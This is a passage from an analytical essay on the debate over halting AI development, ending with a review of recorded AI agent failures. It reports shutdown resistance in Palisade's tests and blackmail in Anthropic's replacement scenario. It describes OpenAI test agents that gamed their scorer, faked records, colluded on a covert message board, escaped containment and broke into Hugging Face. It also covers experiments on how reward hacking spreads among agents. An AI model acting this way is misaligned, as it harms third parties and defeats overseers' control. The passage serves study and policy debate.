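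He also disputes who carries the burden of proof. He had demanded that OpenAI account for any copies of its escaped agent, and in comments on the forum LessWrong he wrote that the onus was on the company to do so "to a very high confidence level", even if nobody thought it likely that a copy had got away. Drug companies already work under a similar rule, since they must show that a drug is safe before they sell it. That is a good precedent for licensing but a weaker one for a halt, because drug regulators don't make the whole industry wait for proof that new drugs in general are safe.

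The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that a government should not wait to act until it can measure a risk. He imagines government scientists who report a substantial risk of enormous harm from a new technology but can't put a number on it. Few people would want the head of the scientists' agency to ignore their warning. The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar case in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), arguing that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. He concludes that people should be careful and study the problem, a much milder response than closing chip factories.

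More drastic remedies should require more proof. Mattila's plausibility test seems about right for a licence, and the signatures of hundreds of researchers on the 2023 statement on extinction go a long way towards meeting it. Dismantling an industry should require more, including some account of what people would lose.

### Freedom of speech and the power of the state

Mattila also fears that enforcement would make a free country less free. He argues that AI systems are ultimately code and information, so limits on them would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business.

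In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Officials apparently feared that users could get past Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test and no agreed threshold for danger. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) pointed out that President Trump had recently signed an order that expressly rejected mandatory licensing.

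The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, rival models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary scheme that encourages companies to submit models for security testing 30 days before release. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the aim was just to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon".

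Whatever the motive, officials with power over releases can use it to punish a company they dislike. But the government had that power without a licensing law. A law with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic better grounds to fight the order. Transformer objects mainly to how officials acted, and accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. The episode is therefore a stronger argument against official discretion than against licensing. It is an even weaker argument against a halt with a fixed numerical limit, which would leave officials less room to favour some companies over others.

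#### Is code protected speech?

EFF argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the encryption export rules it once fought, though it concedes that the risks may eventually justify limited regulation. In the 1990s, the State Department used those rules to stop Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, from sharing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and his paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that source code, the form of a program that people can read, is speech under the First Amendment, according to the legal website Lawfare.

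Elon Musk's company xAI took the argument further in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI called developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If courts agree, they may apply strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that its rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law later that month, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The suspension doesn't settle the free-speech question. xAI also objected to a state's influence over what its models express, not to a limit on how powerful they may be.

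Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how First Amendment arguments like Bernstein's would fare against stricter controls. Bernstein's case never reached the Supreme Court and doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the parameters that training produces. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against First Amendment protection for weights. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to survive in court if Congress creates it and gives developers proper procedures. They worry more that the licensing agency would be too slow.

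A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. Courts presume that a government may not stop speech in advance, so the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. The First Amendment doesn't cover hardware, so Krueger's plan to remove chips, though the most drastic of the proposed halts, raises fewer free-speech problems than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban research.

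Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, wants lawyers to go beyond "code is speech" and argue that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression. Mowshowitz, who quotes Ball in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, agrees that code is speech but replies that governments already regulate many kinds of speech. Amos Toh, who works on civil liberties at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses hidden from the public as well as public releases (Toh (2026), *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). Requiring a licence to release a model would not restrain a company or an army that used it in secret.

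### Rules that protect the biggest companies

According to Mattila, heavy-handed regulation slows innovation and lets "the most politically connected firms concentrate power among themselves". This is partly because complying costs a small company as much as a large one. Suppose the tests and lawyers for the invoice agent's licence cost $2 million. A firm with $2 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $4 million would spend half. Large companies can also afford lobbyists to shape the rules, and they sometimes ask for rules themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, proposed a federal licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023.

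The objection is strongest against licences for individual agents, because thousands of small companies can build an agent from another company's model. Exempting small firms would leave a gap, since their agents can also empty a bank account. Publishing a standard set of tests and having the government pay for them would help more.

Licences for frontier models would exclude few small companies, since hardly any can afford to train such a model. A halt would hurt the leading companies far more than licensing would, because they spend the most on developing the next model. But it could also protect them from competition. If everyone had to stop training and existing models stayed in use, the company with the best model at the time would keep its lead until the halt ended. Krueger's inference-only chips could make this worse, because a newcomer would need both a model and official approval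 to run it. His original plan would avoid the problem by taking away everyone's chips.

Power may also become concentrated without regulation. In *Stop AI*, Krueger warns that AI itself could give power to authoritarian leaders or AI companies. Mattila would therefore need to show that regulated companies would have more power than unregulated ones. That may be true under badly designed licences, but it is not true under every rule.

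### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered the best-known alternative to Krueger's view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to spread as slowly. A laboratory may invent a better method in a month, but companies have to turn it into products, and customers have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. People adopt new tools even more slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill.

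Narayanan and Kapoor infer that society will have time to notice problems and correct them. They would control AI with ordinary methods, such as restricting what a system can access, monitoring it and auditing the results. Keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands creates a single point of failure, so they prefer resilience, which means having many defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do great harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

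Timandra Harkness makes a practical version of the argument in UnHerd (2026), responding to a British bill to prohibit superintelligence. She points out that a fire at one electricity substation closed Heathrow, and concludes that governments should strengthen infrastructure and hold users of AI responsible for the harm it does, instead of making "futile attempts" to prevent its development. Restrictions can also weaken defences. EFF cites an open letter in which cybersecurity experts complained that the order against Anthropic kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

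Krueger's response, written in January 2026, is that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This doesn't apply to defences that make extinction less likely in the first place. If laboratories that sell DNA check their customers' orders, it is harder for anyone, human or AI, to make a pathogen. But governments can strengthen the electricity grid whether or not they halt AI development, so Harkness's examples support more work on resilience but don't show that a halt would be a mistake.

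Relying on slow adoption has a more serious problem. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI may also take ten years to replace its insecure software, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. AI companies also use each model in their own research immediately, so progress could accelerate inside a few laboratories before most businesses had changed anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The concession appears in a list of common ground they published in late 2025 with Lifland and other members of the AI Futures Project. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such AI will arrive soon. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, he argues that agents built on language models cannot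 become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. But uneven abilities offer little protection if a system doesn't need the ones it lacks. Krueger remarks in *Stop AI Now* that a superintelligent system could probably manage without a sense of smell.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics want more regulation but dislike the talk of extinction. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda, made a similar argument in The Guardian in February 2026. His headline began *No, the human-robot singularity isn't here* and also included a call for action to govern AI.

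The word "rogue" may help the companies. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that people describe faulty models as escaping or hallucinating, as if they were human. If the public thinks that agents act on their own, it may overlook the people responsible. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but reports that worried researchers increasingly want AI to slow down.

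This is a fair criticism of much news coverage but less so of Krueger, who wants to consider prosecuting the people who build rogue systems. *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* also discusses present problems, such as Moltbook's security flaws and the lack of basic safety documentation for most agents.

Some evidence suggests that worry about extinction doesn't displace worry about AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about that, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. The experiments didn't measure how legislators divide their time, which is more limited than the public's capacity for worry.

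Krueger also argues in *Stop AI* that mass unemployment or the destruction of democracy would be bad enough to justify stopping even if there were no risk of extinction. But governments have other ways to deal with those dangers, such as taxes and competition law, and a halt is not obviously the best one. A halt would also do little about biased hiring software or stolen data if existing models stayed in use. People who care most about present harms could reasonably support a halt and still put their own efforts elsewhere.

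### The lives and growth that a halt would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, now argues against waiting very long to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for someone with a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI often do. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so the old and the sick would lose most from a delay.

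It is possible to work out how much safety a halt would have to buy. Let *b* be the number of lives, in millions, that more capable AI would have saved each year, and let *D* be the length of the halt in years. The halt then costs *D* × *b* million lives. Extinction would kill about 8,200 million people, so if only present lives count, the halt breaks even when it lowers the probability of extinction by:

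*D* × *b* ÷ 8,200

Nobody knows how many lives future AI would save, but suppose that *b* is 5. A ten-year halt would then lead to 50 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and would need to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. The highest possible value of *b* is about 62, which would mean that AI immediately prevented every death in the world.

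| Lives saved each year (assumed) | Break-even for a 1-year halt | Break-even for a 10-year halt | Break-even for a 50-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 million | 0.06 points | 0.6 points | 3 points |
| 62 million | 0.8 points | 7.6 points | 38 points |

The true value of *b* would probably be low at first. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients. The value would also be lower under a halt that kept existing models, since people would lose only the improvements later models would bring. But the table leaves out the income gains from growth, which can lift people out of poverty. If those gains matter beyond the lives they save, a halt has to reduce the risk by more to be justified.

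The case for a halt depends on how far it would lower the risk, not on how high the risk is. Someone who thinks a ten-year halt would lower the risk from 10 percent to 9 should favour it if AI would save 5 million lives a year, and oppose it if AI would save all 62 million people who die each year.

#### If future people count

The break-even point is lower if people not yet born count too. If extinction would also prevent another 100 billion lives, roughly 750 years of births at today's rate, the ten-year halt breaks even at about 0.05 points instead of 0.6.

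But other causes of extinction also matter more on this view. If dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics carried a combined 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end them, a ten-year delay would add about 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against these other dangers and finds that accepting a few percent of risk from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

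#### If the halt only postpones the danger, or fails

The world might also learn nothing during the halt and face the same risk ten years later. In that case, 50 million people would have died for lack of AI without any reduction in the risk. If each of them lost 30 years, the total loss would be 1.5 billion years of life. But delaying extinction by ten years would give 8.2 billion people up to 82 billion more years between them, so postponement alone would justify the halt if the risk is above about 2 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption of 30 years, and Bostrom expects people to gain far more.

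A failed halt could be worse than none. Suppose a halt has an even chance of working and lowering the risk by 2 points, but if it fails, careful developers stop, reckless ones carry on in secret, and the risk rises by 1 point. The average reduction is half a point, just short of the 0.6 needed. Bostrom adds that a pause could also backfire by coming too early and discrediting later ones, moving AI into the military, or turning into a permanent ban.

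#### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch of superintelligence everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years equals about 40 expected years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 percent.

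Few people want to wait forever, so his model of when to launch is more useful. Let *p* be the risk of extinction from launching today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ the annual death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. The best time to wait, in years, is:

(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, close to Krueger's estimate, the wait is just over nine years. So even a model that tends to support early launch implies a long delay for someone who accepts Krueger's view of the danger.

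The model also overestimates how many people would die during a delay. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom sets the death rate at one in 40 each year, or 2.5 percent. The actual rate is about 0.76 percent, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the best wait for a 20 percent risk is about eleven years instead of eight months, or a little less after accounting for the ageing of today's population.

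The formula also weakens Krueger's case if safety research is slow. If research reduced a 20 percent risk by only 1 percent a year, waiting would not be worthwhile at either death rate. A halt might slow research that much if it took away the large models researchers need to study, which is a reason to prefer a halt that keeps existing models.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis and says that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have a system ready to launch, then pausing for months or a few years to test it. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers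 can then study the system itself.

Krueger considers a similar plan in *Stop AI Now* and says it requires people to know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and make sure nobody removes the ability to stop in the meantime. He doubts that any of these will happen. His criticism is strong if a system might endanger its developers before anyone launches it. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests suggest that people can't assume a system is harmless before launch.

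### Does uncertainty decide the matter?

Krueger sometimes argues as though these calculations were unnecessary. In *Stop AI*, he grants that nobody knows whether AI will cause any of the disasters he fears, but says "that just means we shouldn't risk it". In *Stop AI Now*, he borrows Bengio's image of people racing into fog that may hide a cliff, which they wouldn't see in time to stop.

The economist Tyler Cowen drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argued that any one prediction about such a distant future is unlikely to be right, so "we should take the plunge", as quoted in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander calls this a fallacy, because not knowing what will happen is no reason to assume it will be safe.

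Krueger's version has a similar weakness. Nobody knows what will happen without more capable AI either, and a halt might leave people defenceless against a pandemic that AI could have stopped. Both choices are risky, so the advice not to risk it doesn't help choose between them. Krueger also needs the premise that a halt would lower the overall risk by enough to outweigh the harm it would do. If AI would save 5 million lives a year, a ten-year halt would need to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.6 percentage points, and someone as worried as Krueger could easily believe that it would. Someone who puts that risk at 1 percent would have to believe that the halt would remove more than half of it. If AI would save all 62 million people who die each year, that second person couldn't justify a ten-year halt by counting only people alive today, because the halt couldn't lower the risk by more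 than 1 point.

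## What recorded failures of AI agents show

In his Guardian and Fortune articles of March 2026, Krueger cited a website full of agents' posts, three brief reports of agents misbehaving, and laboratory tests in which models avoided being shut down. Most of this evidence is weaker than he suggests. The most serious known failure of AI agents came that July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. Investigators have since read much of what those agents wrote during the break-in.

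### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for agents only. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion, debated whether they were conscious and called for the end of humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and Krueger opened his Guardian article with it.

Researchers at the security company Wiz looked at the site's database, which its creator had left open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. The site couldn't check whether a post came from an AI, so people could write posts themselves under an agent's name. Huamani (2026) also noted in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI.

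Krueger knew about the impersonation and relied instead on the upvotes and sympathetic comments under the "total purge" post, which he described as "presumably coming from other AIs". But anyone who registers a thousand agents can have them all vote the same way. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts produced 32 percent of the comments on the site in two weeks of data.

Li also tried to identify which agents were acting on their own. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. People who tell an agent to post do so at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. For example, an average gap of six hours with a standard deviation of two hours gives about 0.33. Li treated a result below 0.5 as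 a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral topics that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Li's measure of autonomy is rough, because a person can also make a program post on a schedule. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a Moltbook message containing a request for agents to copy it into all their future posts. Seven accounts posting at equal rates produced most of the copies. One person was probably running them all, but Li's measure could easily class them as autonomous because they posted so regularly. A few other agents reposted the message, but there is no evidence that anyone copied it from them, and they stopped when the seven accounts stopped.

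The best-documented harm on Moltbook came from a human mistake. The site's creator had an AI write all the code and did not secure the database, which exposed 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages. Moltbook therefore supports Krueger's complaint that people trust AI with too much, but it is very poor evidence that agents turn against people when they interact with each other.

### The three incidents in Fortune

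Krueger's Fortune article describes an agent that published an attack on a software engineer, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and a Chinese agent that mined cryptocurrency. "Three in three weeks is a pattern," he wrote on 27 March, dating Yue's case to two weeks earlier. But his Guardian article of 6 March had already mentioned both Yue's emails and the attack on the engineer, so the three incidents can't all have happened in the three weeks before the Fortune article. Even a correct count would be little evidence of how often agents misbehave without knowing how many ran without trouble.

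Yue had given her agent access to her inbox. According to Krueger, she had told it not to act without her approval, but it deleted emails anyway and ignored her repeated orders to stop. The cause may have been ordinary, since the software around a model can lose a typed instruction during a long job. Krueger adds that the agent later admitted breaking the instruction. That admission doesn't show that it knowingly disobeyed, because a model asked to explain itself composes a plausible answer from the text in front of it. The case does show that typing "stop" doesn't reliably stop an agent. Yue lost some emails but kept control of her computer, where she could still stop the agent.

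In the engineer's case, the agent submitted code to his project, and after he rejected it, the agent published an article accusing him of prejudice. Evidently nobody had to approve what the agent published, and the harm was to the engineer's reputation. Krueger does not say what the agent's owner had told it to do, which greatly affects how well the case supports his argument. If the owner had told it to fight back against critics, a person was using software to harass somebody. But if the owner had asked only for useful code, the agent, without being told to, attacked a man who was in its way, which is much closer to what Krueger fears.

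The mining case is the hardest to interpret. The Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power from the system it was running on to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger writes that "we have no idea why", though the researchers responsible gave a confusing explanation. Mining pays whoever controls the account that receives the coins. If that account belonged to an employee or an outside hacker, then a person used the agent to steal computing power. If the agent set up the account itself, without being asked, the case would be real evidence that agents may gather resources for their own use. Krueger reasonably complains that AI developers had no duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate, but his example remains unexplained.

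### Tests of shutdown and replacement

Krueger also cites experiments. The best-known ones on shutdown come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 2025 it gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. The models could edit the file that carried out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 disabled the file in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, and in some conditions a model interfered with the shutdown up to 97 percent of the time.

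These rates varied a lot with the wording of the instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems, which they could not do if the computer shut down, so many may have been following the more prominent of two conflicting orders. In the runs without an order to allow shutdown, o3 wasn't disobeying any instruction. An operator who needs to stop a machine will not care much why it resists, but the experiments don't show that the models valued their own survival.

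Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether AI models would act harmfully when threatened with replacement. Sixteen models from several developers each played an email assistant at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the assistant and that he was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. In a more extreme version, the executive was in a server room without enough oxygen, and the assistant could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Krueger summarises this result as AI being "willing to kill to survive".

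He leaves out how artificial the situation was. The researchers had placed the threat and the means of blackmail side by side, with few other ways for the assistant to avoid replacement, and they called the lethal version extremely contrived. Explicit instructions against such behavior cut one model's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent, which is still too high to be safe. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55 percent) than when it wrote that it was probably in a test (6.5 percent). This is some evidence against the common objection that the models were only playing along with an obvious story, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written and did not control what it believed. The rates measure how often models from 2025 resorted to blackmail in one carefully built scenario, and cannot be used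 to estimate how often agents do such things at work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents powered by two OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale. Apart from a technical report by OpenAI, the fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed transcripts from about 1,300 agents.

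The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of text called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It tried to contain the agents by cutting them off from the internet, though they could still install software from a server inside the company.

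Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be very persistent, and gave some agents enough computing power to work for days. Many that could not solve their task looked for a way to cheat. They discovered that they could leave notes for one another on the shared software server, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

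The main events were:

- 12 May: during training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a file. By 26 May agents are using the notes to help each other get onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this around the same time.
- 26 June: agents gain administrator control of the software server. A monitoring tool raises an alarm the next day, but on-call staff decide that the test need not stop.
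- 4 to 7 July: the agents' traffic crashes the server. OpenAI wipes it, closes the weaknesses it has found and resumes testing.
- 8 July: agents create a new message board and reach the internet again.
- 10 to 11 July: they find Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online, and then get into the company's servers.
- 13 July: Hugging Face shuts them out.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it. It does not know which model was involved.
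- 20 July: OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents, while investigating an alarm about its own systems. It tells the public the next day.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers to recognise that its own agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The warnings went back about two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alarm in June, when staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and let them continue. OpenAI admits that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

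#### What the agents were after

A model's aim can only be inferred, but METR's investigators could read the reasoning these models wrote out before each action. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test, but according to METR, within hours of setting up the message board the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They expected the scoring program to read their records and reject a flag they had obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked.

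In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". METR describes one agent that refused to take part. It also describes an agent that proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as "social engineering", or manipulating a real person. Both were working from a sandbox that agents had hacked. So the training had left some restraint,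 but it did not prevent the attack. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the others. One had to accept "permadeath", the permanent loss of its target program, before it ran an experiment. This is difficult to explain if each agent was only trying to maximise its own score, though some thought they had already spoiled their chances. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and that the habit carried over to a setting where nobody had permitted it. The agents' behaviour doesn't suggest an instinct for self-preservation either, and survival was not among the seven motives that METR counted across the 100 agents.

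The agents' deception was mostly aimed at machines. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the faked records METR found were small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. Agents also gave innocent-sounding descriptions to harmful changes they made to Hugging Face's code, which could have misled the company's staff. METR found little sign of plans to deceive people at OpenAI.

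The transcripts behind that finding were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says these agents made errors, sometimes sided with the agent whose record they were reading, and may have lied without anyone noticing. OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and removed some details from its report.

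#### The damage

Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained administrator-level access to part of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also used a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and someone's account at another service. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. At OpenAI, agents took control of part of the research systems but did not reach customer data, and nobody was hurt in any of these events.

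The agents directed the attack from OpenAI's test environment, sending commands to small programs they had placed on Hugging Face's machines. People often say that the agents "escaped", but this is much less than the independent copy Krueger worries about. The one hint of something more durable came on 19 July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left on the software server and used them to regain administrator control. The earlier agents' access had outlasted their runs without any model having to copy itself.

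People created most of the conditions that led to the attack. OpenAI instructed agents to hack, removed the safeguards, gave them some impossible tasks and restarted the test after the first break-out. Its training had also accidentally rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the program was stored, submitted an exact copy and received the reward. But nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, and the instruction that should have ruled it out did not work. METR adds that agents from other companies have also used improvised message boards, so at least that part of the behaviour isn't limited to one research model.

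### How cheating spreads among agents

More than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board before the attack joined it after it began. They may have been copying each other, or they may have acted alike because they had the same training and the same impossible tasks. The transcripts can't show which, but a researcher can find out with an experiment that changes what an agent sees and keeps everything else the same.

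*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write short programs, and one of the tests for each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test accepted, but the instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether each was accepted.

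| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it and nearly always rejected it | 34% |

A cheat in the record might encourage other agents by suggesting that cheating is allowed, or by showing them how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat, probably because it was the only working solution they had seen. Instructions could also imply permission. When told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without having seen a cheat.

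The effect was strong but did not always last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. The tendency to cheat came mostly from the text of the conversation, since the experiments never changed the models. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, one planted cheater started an outbreak that reached 30 percent within a few rounds. Yet none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

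Honest agents could also discourage others from cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings were far less effective after the cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82 percent still cheated. The results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how models rank may depend on the set-up.

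Unlike what happened on Moltbook, these results support Krueger's claim about groups. The same model, under the same rule, behaved very differently once it could see what others had done, and a developer who tested it only on its own would have missed this. The experiments also make it more likely that copying partly explains what happened in July, when agents again had tasks they could not pass honestly and could read about other agents' cheating. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and cheating on a faulty programming test harms nobody. Agents that copy a teammate's shortcut might still refuse to copy something plainly dangerous. On Moltbook, where agents also read each other's posts, a few reposted the self-copying message, but there is no evidence that their reposts spread it further.

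### Could agents run without permission?

A few months before the break-in, METR had assessed whether AI companies could lose control of the agents they use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether such agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

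METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. They could also remove private information from the report, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important. These terms would tend to soften the report, but METR stands by its conclusions.

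OpenAI had started the July agents and was paying for their computing, so they were not quite a rogue deployment, though it did not know what they were doing. The incident still gives some idea of how well METR's judgement held up. The agents did far more damage than "small" suggests, and they regained internet access after OpenAI wiped their message board and closed the route they had used. But Hugging Face was able to shut them out, and OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alarm on 19 July. The agents lasted as long as they did mainly because nobody was making the determined effort METR had in mind. They were also more capable than the agents METR had assessed in the spring, so the incident can't confirm that its judgement would still apply.

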